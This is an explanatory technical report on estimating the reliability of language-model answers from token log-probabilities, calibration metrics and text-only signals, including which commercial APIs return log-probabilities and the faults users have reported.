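# Judging the reliability of language model answers with and without token log-probabilities

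## Log-probabilities, hallucination and how detectors are scored

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before writing each token it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. These probabilities tend to be lower and more evenly spread when an answer is wrong, so developers use them to pick out answers that need checking. Many people who build on commercial models cannot do this. They use the model through an API, a programming interface that takes in a question and sends back a reply, and Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pinocchio* that many such interfaces do not return the probabilities. These users must judge answers from text alone, using the confidence the model states, the agreement among repeated answers, or the verdict of a second model. How much reliability they lose by doing so depends first on what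 the probabilities measure.

### From scores to text

At every step the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The vocabulary can be very large. Moslonka, Garnier and colleagues (2025), in *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate*, give a figure of 131,072 tokens for Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download). A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. For token i with score zᵢ,

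pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes the values add up to 1. T is the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the result.

Suppose the text so far is "The capital of France is" and the vocabulary holds only three tokens, "Paris", "Lyon" and "a", with scores 6, 3 and 2. At T = 1 their probabilities are 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. The program draws one token at random using these probabilities, or takes the most likely one (greedy decoding). It then adds the token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. It stops when it chooses a special token that marks the end of the answer.

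Raising T to 2 would cut the probability of "Paris" to 0.74, and lowering T to 0.5 would raise it to 0.997. The sampling temperature, which has nothing to do with what the model has learned, usually does not affect the returned values, because OpenAI's API and the open-source serving program vLLM typically compute them at T = 1, as Moslonka and colleagues note.

A log-probability is the natural logarithm of one of these probabilities. It is −0.07 for "Paris" and −3.07 for "Lyon". Zero would mean certainty, and lower values mean less likely tokens. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it. This product becomes tiny for long answers, so it is easier to add the log-probabilities instead. For example, an answer of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a probability below one in a billion, but its log-probabilities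 add up to −21.1.

Each token's probability is conditioned on the text before it, so once a wrong token is in the text, the tokens that continue from it may all be highly probable. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, observed that tokens after the first often had high probability whether or not the answer was correct, so one of their certainty measures used only the probability of the first answer token.

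### Wording, meaning and truth

A log-probability measures how likely a particular wording is. Discussions of "model confidence" often conflate this with how firmly the model settles on one meaning and with whether the answer is true, which is what people want to know when deciding whether to trust it.

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses the replies "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" to show that different wordings can have the same meaning. Suppose a model gives them probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.20. Each wording has a probability below one half, but their shared meaning has a probability of 0.95. A low probability for one sentence may therefore only reflect that the model could phrase the same answer in several ways.

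The probability a model gives to an answer's meaning can differ from the probability that the answer is true, and this gap is harder to close. Suppose that 19 of every 20 training passages on the question state that the Great Wall of China is visible to the naked eye from the Moon, which is false. When asked whether it is visible, a model that reproduces the corpus faithfully will give "yes" a probability of about 0.95. That figure describes the corpus accurately, but the answer is wrong. Asking again does not help, because about 19 in 20 replies will repeat the error. A detector that uses only the model's probabilities or the agreement among its replies will therefore accept the answer. Farquhar and colleagues do not claim that their method catches such errors. It targets what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that vary arbitrarily with the random seed.

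Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace confabulations to how models are trained and scored. They asked the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of the paper's first author, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. In their account, the first stage of training fits a model to the distribution of text, which produces errors even when the text contains none. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, they expect the error rate after that stage to be at least the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to abstain, but most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for "I don't know", so models score better by guessing. A model with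 no settled answer will therefore usually give one anyway, and signs of its uncertainty have to be found somewhere other than the plain text of the reply.

Some confident errors fit neither pattern. Simhi and colleagues picked out quiz and search questions that a model answered correctly on repeated attempts, then asked them again in altered prompts, including one in the voice of a child with a school project. The instruction-tuned Llama model originally answered that concentrated hydrochloric acid gives off hydrogen chloride. Under the child's prompt it answered hydrogen gas, with a probability of 0.98 and almost no variation in meaning across samples. The same model had given the right answer under plainer wording, so this is not a consistent error like the one about the Great Wall. Between 10% and 40% of the errors in this experiment had certainty scores above the threshold that best separated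 right answers from wrong ones.

In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) found that altered prompts produced errors on only 3% to 14% of the questions a model could otherwise answer consistently, and that 9% to 43% of those errors were made with high certainty. The models were small by current standards, with at most 9 billion parameters, and some of the prompts deliberately invited mistakes, so the percentages may not carry over to current commercial systems. But because models make some errors with high certainty and also learn misconceptions, even a perfect measure of a model's own uncertainty would not catch every false answer.

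### What the user gets to see

Access to probabilities comes in degrees. The table uses the example of the capital of France; providers differ in which level they offer.

| Level of access | What the user receives | What the user can compute |
|---|---|---|
| Full distribution | A probability for every token in the vocabulary | Any probability-based score, including the exact spread of probability at each step |
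| Top-k log-probabilities (here k = 2) | "Paris" −0.07, "Lyon" −3.07 | The likelihood of the answer, the lead of the likeliest token over its rivals, an estimate of the spread |
| Chosen token only | "Paris" −0.07 | The likelihood of the answer as written, with no view of the alternatives |
| Text only | "Paris" | Nothing from the probabilities |

Full distributions are mostly available only to people who run an open-weight model on their own machines, and they can also inspect its internal activations. Having only the top-k probabilities seems to lose little information. On 180,000 tokens from Mistral-Small, Moslonka and colleagues measured how much probability lay outside the k likeliest tokens, and by k = 10 the median was below 0.0001. The median somewhat understates the loss, because an error detector depends most on the unusual steps where probability spreads widely, and a short list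 leaves out the most at those steps. Still, much more is lost lower down the table, where first the alternative tokens and then all the probabilities are unavailable.

Researchers use "black-box" for different levels of access. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, use it for settings where only the model's visible output is available, as do Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*. But Moslonka and colleagues use it for an API that returns top-k log-probabilities, and Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, say their detector needs "black-box access to token logits". Neither of these two detectors works with an API that returns only text.

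*UQLM* (2025), which describes a software toolkit for scoring answers, calls methods that use token probabilities "white-box". Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, call them "gray-box" and reserve "white-box" for methods that use a model's internals. Classifications also differ for P(True), which is the probability a model gives to the token "True" when asked whether a proposed answer is true. Kang and colleagues list it as black-box, while Agnimo and colleagues list it as white-box. From here on, "black-box" describes methods that use only text, and "probability-based" describes methods that need log-probabilities from the model under judgment, including P(True).

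### Scoring a detector

To test a detector, researchers need answers already marked right or wrong. In most of these tests, a "hallucination" is an answer that doesn't match a reference answer. *HACK* used exact string matching, and when the researchers checked forty supposed hallucinations by hand, one was essentially correct. Moslonka and colleagues had another language model compare answers with references, and human annotators agreed with it on 1,275 of 1,333 cases (95.7%). A few percent of the labels are therefore probably wrong, so small differences between detectors deserve little weight.

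Other benchmarks count an answer as a hallucination if a supplied document doesn't support it, even if the answer is true. Agnimo and colleagues tested 46 uncertainty scores on four benchmarks with different definitions of hallucination and found that the link between uncertainty and hallucination varied widely and was often weak. Their three models are small and date from 2023, but the result is a good reason to check how each study defined a wrong answer before comparing figures.

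The most common metric is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the fraction of pairs, each made up of one correct and one wrong answer, in which the correct answer has the higher confidence score. For example, three correct answers with scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two wrong ones with 0.8 and 0.3 form six pairs. The correct answer at 0.9 scores higher than both wrong ones, while those at 0.7 and 0.4 score higher only than the one at 0.3, so AUROC is 4/6, or 0.67. Ties count as half, random scores give 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1. The AUROC of 0.862 that Hayes and colleagues report for their text-only detector means that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one about 86 times in 100.

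AUROC uses only the order of the scores, while calibration concerns their values. If a model is well calibrated, about 90% of the answers it gives with a confidence of 0.9 are right. If it gives ten answers at that confidence and seven are right, it is overconfident by 0.2, though with so few answers a perfectly calibrated model would get seven or fewer right about 7% of the time by chance. Expected calibration error (ECE) extends this comparison to many levels of confidence. The analyst sorts answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it. For the ten answers above, ECE is 0.2. If the model gives ten more answers at a confidence of 0.6 and six are right, ECE falls to 0.1.

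The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A lower score is better. For the original ten answers, it is (7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.25. If the model had stated 0.7 each time, the score would have been 0.21 and the calibration error zero. The remaining 0.21 is due to the model giving right and wrong answers the same confidence.

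That last case is perfectly calibrated but useless for finding errors, since every pair is a tie and AUROC is 0.5. Scores can also rank answers perfectly but be badly calibrated. If five correct answers score 0.99 and five wrong ones score 0.95, every pair is in the right order and AUROC is 1. But average confidence is 0.97 and only half the answers are right, so ECE is 0.47 with bins a tenth wide. Bad calibration is easier to repair than bad ranking. A few hundred labelled answers may be enough to map the raw scores onto realistic probabilities without changing their order, but no such mapping can rank answers that all have the same score. This is why comparisons of detectors rely on AUROC, though a good AUROC does not mean that an answer scored 0.8 has an 80% chance of being right.

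Most users want a confidence score so that they can act on it, usually by selective answering, where the system withholds answers that score below a threshold. Wang and Zhang list alternatives that include sending those answers to a stronger model or a human expert. With the five answers from the AUROC example, answering everything gives 60% accuracy. Withholding the answer at 0.3 raises this to 75%. Also withholding the one at 0.4 lowers it to 67%, because that answer was correct and the wrong answer at 0.8 remains. Agnimo and colleagues summarise the whole curve of answer quality against the share of answers withheld as a prediction–rejection ratio, which is 1 for a detector that removes the worst answers first, 0 for random removal and negative for anything worse than random.

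The right threshold depends on calibration. A user who can tolerate one error in ten can accept answers with a calibrated score of 0.9 or more, but needs labelled examples to find the cut-off for an uncalibrated score. The threshold also depends on how often the model errs, which AUROC doesn't take into account. If a detector flags 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones, four flags in five are justified when half of all answers are wrong. When only 5% are wrong, about one flag in six is justified, so most of the flagged answers the user checks are right.

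## Which providers return log-probabilities

OpenAI and Google both give less access to log-probabilities on their newest models than on some older ones. OpenAI does not return them for GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model, and users report that Google's Gemini 3 models stopped returning them during 2026. On several other OpenAI models, access depends on "reasoning effort", a setting that controls how much text a model generates to work through a problem before it answers. These models apparently return log-probabilities only when the setting is "none", which makes them answer straight away.

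The table shows whether log-probabilities are available for each model, with the date of the evidence. The user reports come from the companies' developer forums. Each report describes what the API did for one account at one time and is not a commitment by the company.

| Model | Log-probabilities | Alternatives per token | Must reasoning be off? | Temperature | Basis and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
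| GPT-6 Astra | No | None | Cannot be turned off | Fixed | Company documentation, November 2026 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | No | None | Cannot be turned off | Fixed | Company documentation, November 2026 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Apparently | Not stated | Yes | Apparently adjustable with reasoning off | Implied by company documentation, November 2026 |
| GPT-5.4 | Yes | 20 in the latest test | Yes | API accepts 0 | User tests, undated |
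| GPT-5.2 | Yes | 1, with errors at 2 or more | Yes | API accepts 0 | User tests, undated |
| GPT-5.1 | Yes | At least 5 | Yes | API accepts 0 | User tests, undated |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.6 Flash | No | None | Does not apply | Not stated | User reports, August 2026 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | 1 to 20 | Not stated | Not stated | Company post, July 2025; user report, August 2026 |
| Open-weight model on the user's own machine | Yes | Up to the whole vocabulary | No | Adjustable | The user controls the software |

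None of this applies to Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek or Mistral, so users of their models need to check the documentation for the exact version they plan to use. Customers of companies that host open-weight models for a fee need to check too, because they get only what the host's interface returns.

### OpenAI

According to OpenAI's *Changelog* entry for 3 September 2026, developers who move to Astra can no longer set reasoning effort to "none", request log-probabilities, or choose their own temperature or top_p (a setting that restricts sampling to the most likely tokens).

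OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, has a more general rule that developers must remove the parameters for log-probabilities, temperature and top_p from requests unless reasoning effort is "none". Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't have that setting, so neither can return log-probabilities. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do have it, and the rule implies that they return log-probabilities at "none". However, OpenAI doesn't promise this in the guide or state how many alternative tokens the models return, and users found faults in earlier models at this setting. Developers should send a test request before building anything that relies on log-probabilities.

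A newer version of a model may no longer return log-probabilities. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol on 22 September and GPT-6.1 Sol a week later, and only GPT-6 Sol accepts "none". OpenAI recommends "low" for programs that move from "none" to GPT-6.1 Sol or Astra. A program that checks confidence would then lose its log-probabilities and its control over temperature, which affects how much repeated answers vary. Terra defaults to "medium", so developers who don't change the setting get no log-probabilities from it either.

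The restriction is older than GPT-6. In the forum discussion *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a developer says they used log-probabilities to judge answers drawn from retrieved documents, but lost access to them when moving from GPT-4o to GPT-5-mini. Another user replies that no OpenAI reasoning model since the first, o1-preview, had returned them. GPT-5.1 then made them available again when reasoning effort was set to "none". According to a user in a second discussion, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, OpenAI had not listed this among the model's new features.

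Even where "none" works, the probabilities describe only the answer that the model gives without reasoning. Suppose a model at "none" sorts a customer's message into "billing" with a probability of 0.98. At "medium" it might work through the message and choose "shipping". The 0.98 applies only to the first answer, and the API returns no probability for the second. The 22 October 2026 version of OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* advises developers using the older GPT-5.6 models to keep "none" as a baseline for speed and to try "low" as well on work that benefits from reasoning or tools. Developers can therefore get probabilities most easily for simple, high-volume tasks. On hard questions, letting the model reason gives them a better answer but no probability for it.

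### Google

Google took longer to offer log-probabilities and then withdrew them from its newer models. In *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, Dong (2025) announced the feature on 16 July 2025 for Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for developers. Users could request 1 to 20 alternatives for each token. In Dong's example, Gemini 2.5 Flash labels the sentence "I am not sure if I really like this restaurant a lot" as positive, negative or neutral. The log-probabilities are −0.0214 for "Neutral", −4.8219 for "Positive" and −5.6293 for "Negative", or probabilities of about 0.979, 0.008 and 0.004.

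Dong suggests two ways to use these numbers. A program can accept a label only if its probability is above a threshold such as 90%, or it can send the case to a person when the two most likely labels have similar log-probabilities. Here the top two log-probabilities differ by 4.80, so "Neutral" was about 120 times as likely as "Positive", and the program would accept it under either rule.

By April 2026, log-probabilities had stopped working on newer Gemini models. A developer in the forum discussion *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* reports that requests to the preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro worked until the day of the post, then began failing with the message "Logprobs is not supported for this model". A second user had the same problem and guessed that Google was moving the models from preview to full release, and later added that log-probabilities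 had stopped working on Gemini 2.5 too.

The loss of log-probabilities on Gemini 2.5 seems to have been temporary or partial. J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, found that Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them, while 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned none through either Vertex AI or Google AI Studio. J_Kvt asked whether this was a fault or a decision, and whether the feature would come back. The reply, posted by August 2026, was that the behaviour was "currently WAI" (working as intended) and that "logprobs are no longer returned for 3.X models". It did not cover whether the feature would come back.

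The reply sounds official, but its author may not work for Google. The error message is better evidence, because an accidental fault would be unlikely to produce a message naming the feature as one the model does not support. Together, they make it likely that Google deliberately withdrew the feature from Gemini 3, but they do not show whether Gemini 4 returns log-probabilities.

### Faults where access exists

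A model that supports log-probabilities may still fail to return them. Users of OpenAI's API reported all the faults below, and OpenAI may have fixed some of them since.

The discussion about GPT-5.2 began when a developer's requests, which had worked until a few days before, started returning a general server error. Another user could not reproduce that failure but found a related one while testing four models. GPT-5.1 returned up to five alternatives per token. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-codex and GPT-5.4 worked with one alternative but failed with two. In a later test, GPT-5.4 returned results with 20 alternatives, while GPT-5.4-mini still failed.

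A single alternative token adds very little information, because it is usually the token the model chose. Dong's second rule requires a second alternative.

The same tests, in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, showed that a request must enable log-probabilities in one parameter and set the number of alternatives in another. If it only sets the number, the API reports success but leaves out the log-probabilities, so a developer could easily conclude that the model does not support them.

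Some OpenAI models also silently omit log-probabilities when a developer requires a fixed reply format, a feature OpenAI calls Structured Outputs. This affects classification, one of the most common uses, because developers often require a fixed format so that a program can read the label reliably. *GPT-5.1/5.2*, another forum post, describes sending GPT-5.1 the same greeting with and without a required format. The model returned nine log-probabilities without the format and an empty list with it. GPT-5.2 behaved the same way, but the older GPT-4.1 returned log-probabilities with the format switched on. Gemini 2.5 Flash also returned them in Dong's example, which restricted the reply to three labels. On the affected OpenAI models, a developer could ask for the label as ordinary text, but the program would then have to handle replies that match none of the labels.

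In *Truncated probability value returned by GPT4.1*, a developer classifying news stories as real or fake asked GPT-4.1 to write a probability with ten decimal places. The model returned values such as 0.9975 and 0.35, with only about 60 different values across 1,200 stories. These numbers were verbalized confidence, which the model writes as text like the rest of its reply. The developer had not requested log-probabilities, and more decimal places would not have made the numbers more informative.

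Another user in that discussion claims that real log-probabilities have also become coarser. In this user's example from a newer model, the log-probability of the most likely token is higher than those of four alternatives by 13.75, 17.5, 19.75 and 19.875, all multiples of one eighth. The gaps in an example from the older GPT-3.5 show no such pattern. Four gaps from one reply are weak evidence, but if every gap were a multiple of an eighth, the probabilities of two competing tokens could not fall between 50:50 and 53:47, and near 0.9 they would change in steps of about 0.01. A probability threshold would work almost as well as before, though more answers would have identical scores.

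The same user also believes, based on the API's output, that OpenAI removes special tokens from the list and rescales the remaining probabilities. If so, the returned values differ slightly from those the model used, most of all where a special token, such as the one that ends the answer, had a substantial probability of coming next.

### Probabilities from the Decisions API

OpenAI's Decisions API returns probabilities, but only for questions with a limited set of answers. The API runs on GPT-6 Luna, and OpenAI opened it for public testing on 6 October 2026 and released it fully on 22 October. *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (OpenAI, 2026) presents it as a fast way to make the many small choices inside a program, such as where to send a request.

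A developer supplies some text, images or data and asks one of three types of question, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026) describes:

- A "predicate" asks whether a condition is true, and the API returns a probability. In Mynavi News' *OpenAI、判断処理に特化した「Decisions API」を一般提供 GPT-6 Lunaを基盤に高速化* (2026), the example is a value of 0.9 for visible damage to a product.
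- A "choice" picks one of the developer's options. The Italian article *OpenAI lancia Decisions API* (2026) gives the case of a customer who complains of being charged twice. The API picks the billing department with a probability of 0.95 and a separate confidence value of 0.93.
- A "score" places the material on an ordered scale. The result is the average of the levels, weighted by their probabilities, so it can fall between two of them.

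The average can hide uncertainty. On a severity scale from 1 to 3, a model scores 2.0 whether it puts all its probability on level 2 or splits it evenly between levels 1 and 3. A developer who wants to know when the model is uncertain would do better with a predicate or a choice.

These probabilities apply to a question the developer has framed in advance, not to the individual tokens of a written answer, so they do not replace the ones missing from Astra. A developer could submit Astra's answer and ask, as a predicate, whether it is correct. This resembles P(True), except that the probability would come from Luna, a smaller model that may be unable to answer the question or may make the same mistake as Astra.

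A probability from the Decisions API needs the same checks as any other confidence score. Newsroom America reports that an executive at Box, a document storage company, told OpenAI that the service routed 30 insurance certificates about five times faster than OpenAI's standard interface, with the same accuracy. Box sends the less confident cases to human reviewers. With 30 documents, a single error changes accuracy by more than three percentage points, so the test could easily have missed a real difference. Equal accuracy also doesn't show that the cases sent to reviewers were the ones the model got wrong. To check this, Box would need to compare the confidence of right and wrong decisions on a larger labelled set.

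TypeSafe sold this kind of service before OpenAI did, releasing a decision model called Jev in September 2026. Mynavi News reports that Perplexity and Cloudflare also offer their own. A developer whose task has a short list of possible answers may therefore be able to get probabilities from several providers, even when the main model returns none.

### Reasons for withholding them

OpenAI gives no reason for the restriction in its changelog or its GPT-6 guide. The closest thing to an explanation is an error message quoted by a forum user, "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models", which only states the restriction. The reply about Gemini 3 describes the change as intended but also gives no reason.

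Outsiders can only infer why some providers withhold log-probabilities. The probabilities reveal more about a model than its text does and can help others copy it, so a company has a commercial reason to keep them private. A user in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* suggests a technical reason. The user says OpenAI had been running a separate calculation to keep information about special tokens out of the returned values, and probably dropped the feature because of it, but presents no evidence from inside the company.

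## Scores from the token probabilities of one answer

When an API returns log-probabilities, the developer gets one for each token of the answer, sometimes along with those of a few alternative tokens, and has to reduce them to a single score. The usual formulas take a line or two of code and need no further calls to the model. But they often rank the reliability of two answers differently, because they treat length and isolated low-probability tokens differently.

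### Likelihood, perplexity and the least likely token

Suppose a model writes a four-token answer and gives the tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.95 and 0.5. Their product is the sequence likelihood, 0.342. This is the chance that the model would start its reply with exactly these tokens if it sampled at a temperature of 1. The sequence log-likelihood is the sum of the log-probabilities:

log P = log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_T = −1.07

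where T is the number of tokens. Each further token can only lower the sum, so a long answer scores badly even when every token in it is likely. Dividing by T gives the length-normalised log-likelihood, −0.27 in this case, which is the average log-probability per token. Perplexity puts the same average on another scale:

perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + … + log p_T) / T) = 1.31

A perplexity of 1 means that every token had a probability of 1, and a perplexity of 2 means that the tokens were, on average, as unpredictable as fair coin tosses. Perplexity and length-normalised log-likelihood always rank answers' reliability in the same order, so a developer needs only one of them.

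The lowest token probability, 0.5 in the example, reflects only the least likely token in the answer. The rationale is that one wrong name or date is enough to make an answer false. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) includes an equivalent score among its baselines, the largest value of 1/p in a stretch of text, where p is the probability of a token.

The table compares the four-token answer with two longer ones.

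| Answer | Likelihood | Log-likelihood | Perplexity | Lowest token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 tokens: 0.9, 0.8, 0.95, 0.5 | 0.342 | −1.07 | 1.31 | 0.5 |
| 12 tokens, all at 0.9 | 0.282 | −1.26 | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| 20 tokens: 19 at 0.98, one at 0.3 | 0.204 | −1.59 | 1.08 | 0.3 |

Likelihood ranks the 4-token answer safest and the 20-token answer riskiest, and perplexity reverses that order. The lowest token probability ranks the 12-token answer safest and the 20-token answer riskiest. If the 20-token answer's 0.3 token is a surname the model half guessed, perplexity gives its best score to the answer most likely to be wrong, because averaging over 19 easy tokens hides the doubtful one. If that token is just an unusual adverb, the lowest token probability wrongly marks the answer as risky. A reader can't tell which is the case from the probabilities alone.

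The lowest token probability also depends on length, though less obviously than likelihood does. If each token has a 2% chance of having a probability below 0.3, about 8% of 4-token answers and 98% of 200-token answers will contain at least one such token. A fixed cut-off that works for short answers would therefore reject nearly every long one.

A score's name doesn't always match what the software returns. Agnimo and colleagues checked the code of LM-Polygraph, a widely used toolkit, and found that its "Maximum Sequence Probability" is the negative log-likelihood and its "Perplexity" is the logarithm of perplexity. For the 4-token answer, it would report 1.07 and 0.27 instead of 0.342 and 1.31. This doesn't change the order of the answers, but a threshold copied from elsewhere would be wrong.

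### How widely the probability spreads

All these scores use only the tokens the model chose. Token entropy also takes the alternatives into account:

H = −Σᵥ p(v) log p(v)

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. It is zero when one token has all the probability and largest when all tokens are equally likely. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and the maximum for a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens is 11.8 nats. A simpler measure is the gap between the two likeliest tokens, log p(likeliest) − log p(second likeliest), which is zero for a tie.

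Entropy and the gap can suggest opposite changes in uncertainty. If the chosen token has a probability of 0.5 and one other token has the remaining 0.5, entropy is 0.69 and the gap is 0. If the remaining 0.5 is instead split evenly among fifty tokens, entropy rises to 2.65, which suggests more uncertainty, while the gap rises to 3.91, which suggests less. The gap is more useful when a developer is worried that the model will confuse two specific options, such as similar labels. High entropy may mean that the model has no settled answer or that the sentence could continue in many acceptable ways.

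Most methods score a whole answer by averaging the entropy over its tokens, which hides how the entropy is distributed among them. Ten tokens with an entropy of 0.5 each have the same average as nine tokens at zero and one at 5. Villani and colleagues argue that the shape of the distribution, especially its upper tail, carries information that the average loses. Their Calibrated Entropy Score uses this information in a statistical test that needs only one answer. In their experiments with ten models on eight question-answering benchmarks, it did better than every other method that needs only one answer and no access to a model's internals. They found no statistically significant difference between its performance and that of methods that need several answers.

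They also prove that the chance of detecting a hallucination approaches one exponentially fast as the answer gets longer. This result helps least with short factual answers, which provide few entropies to test. No test of this kind can catch a hallucination whose entropies look like those of a correct answer, and the high-certainty errors described by Simhi and colleagues may be hallucinations of this sort.

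Moslonka and colleagues instead handle isolated peaks by splitting each token's entropy into the contributions of the most likely token, the second most likely, and so on. They learn a weight for each rank from labelled answers. Applying the same weights to each token gives a running risk score that a program can display while the model is still writing.

### What a top-k list preserves

Likelihood, perplexity and the lowest token probability depend only on the probabilities of the chosen tokens, so they are exact no matter how few alternatives are listed. The gap requires the probabilities of the two most likely tokens. Entropy depends on the whole vocabulary, so it is less accurate when the list leaves tokens out.

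Suppose an API shows three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The remaining 0.1 belongs to tokens the user can't see. Treating it as one token gives

H ≥ −(0.5 log 0.5 + 0.3 log 0.3 + 0.1 log 0.1 + 0.1 log 0.1) = 1.17 nats

This is a lower bound, because dividing the unseen 0.1 of probability among more tokens can only add entropy. Spreading it evenly over the rest of the vocabulary gives the upper bound. With a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, that adds 0.1 × log(131,069), or 1.18 nats, for a total of 2.35. The gap between the two bounds shrinks in proportion to the unseen probability.

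*HALT* (2026) describes a detector that instead rescales the visible probabilities so that they add to 1. In this example they become 0.56, 0.33 and 0.11, with an entropy of 0.94 nats, which is below the lowest possible true value. The error is usually smaller with longer lists. Across 12 models, the 20 likeliest tokens held between 95% and 99.7% of the probability. Even so, at a step where 5% is missing, the bounds are up to 0.59 nats apart, so a developer should compare entropies only if they come from lists of the same length.

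Truncated lists also allow more specialised measures. The most informative single feature in *HALT* was the entropy of the alternatives to the chosen token. For example, if the chosen token has a probability of 0.5 and the visible alternatives have 0.3 and 0.1, the alternatives are rescaled to 0.75 and 0.25 so that they sum to 1, which gives an entropy of 0.56 nats. The measure doesn't work with an API that returns only one alternative, because the entropy of a single token is always zero.

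Some scores cannot be computed properly from a top-k list, because it leaves out the less likely tokens. One of the 46 scores that Agnimo and colleagues tested, SelfCertainty, averages the log-probabilities of every token in the vocabulary. Each token has equal weight in this average, so a token with a probability of one in a billion affects the score more than most, because its log-probability is a large negative number.

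### Labels of a single token

Classification is the easiest case. If the model replies with one token from a fixed list of labels, the probability of that token is both the likelihood of the whole answer and its lowest token probability. Answer length doesn't affect the score, and there are no filler tokens. A developer can apply a threshold to this probability directly.

The probabilities of the labels may not add up to 1. In Dong's restaurant example for Gemini 2.5 Flash, "Neutral", "Positive" and "Negative" add up to 0.990, although the required format allows no other reply. If those figures reflect real output, the missing 0.01 probably belongs to tokens that the format ruled out, so the API would be reporting probabilities from before the restriction. Dividing by the total raises "Neutral" from 0.979 to 0.988.

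The correction can be much larger when the reply is free text. Suppose a spam filter returns "spam" at 0.50, "Spam" at 0.20 and "legitimate" at 0.10. The two spellings mean the same thing, so the developer should add their probabilities, which gives 0.70 for spam and 0.10 for legitimate. Among replies that use a valid label, the probability of spam is 0.70/0.80, or 0.875. The remaining 0.20 belongs to other replies. It may mean that the model was close to writing an explanation or a refusal, and clearer instructions could reduce it.

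Labels longer than one token have the same problems as ordinary text. "Not spam" and "not sure" may both begin with the token "not", so that token's probability covers both labels. Using single letters or digits as labels usually avoids this. The developer still has to check calibration on labelled examples before treating a probability of 0.875 as an 87.5% chance of being right.

### Different wordings of the same answer

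In longer answers, the probability of a correct meaning may be divided among several wordings, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) studies this effect in multiple-choice questions. One question asks what a human who wants to submerge himself in water should use, and the options are "Coffee cup", "Whirlpool bath", "Cup" and "Puddle". A language model gives much of its probability to "Bathtub", a good answer that isn't on the list. This leaves less for "Whirlpool bath", so "Puddle" may have the highest probability of the four options.

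Correct answers in rare wordings are the most likely to score too low. Holtzman and colleagues explain that GPT-3 picks "USA" over "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America. If "U.S. of A." replaces "USA", GPT-3 gives "Canada" the higher probability, because hardly anyone writes "U.S. of A.".

Their repair compares each option's probability after the question with its probability after a short neutral phrase:

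score = P(option | question) / P(option | neutral phrase)

For one set of questions, the neutral phrase is "? the answer is:". Suppose "Puddle" has a probability of 0.004 after the question and 0.0001 after the neutral phrase, while "Whirlpool bath" has probabilities of 0.002 and 0.00001. "Puddle" is the more likely answer after the question, but it is only 40 times as likely there as after the neutral phrase, while "Whirlpool bath" is 200 times as likely. The repaired score is therefore higher for "Whirlpool bath", the right option.

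Holtzman and colleagues tested this on 13 datasets with models from the GPT-2 and GPT-3 families. The table shows the percentage of questions the largest GPT-3 model answered correctly on four of those datasets.

| Dataset | Raw likelihood | Length-normalised | Divided by neutral probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (science questions) | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 |
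| ARC-Easy (school science tests) | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |

The corrected formula did best on most of the datasets, but each of the three formulas came first on at least one of these four, sometimes by a wide margin. Developers who score options this way need to test the formulas on their own questions.

Competition between wordings sometimes can't change the model's choice. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) checks for this by comparing the total probability outside the listed options with the top option's lead over the next. If the total is smaller than the lead, the choice would stay the same even if every other string were a synonym of the runner-up. For example, if two options have probabilities of 0.60 and 0.25, the remaining 0.15 is less than the lead of 0.35, so the choice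 would not change.

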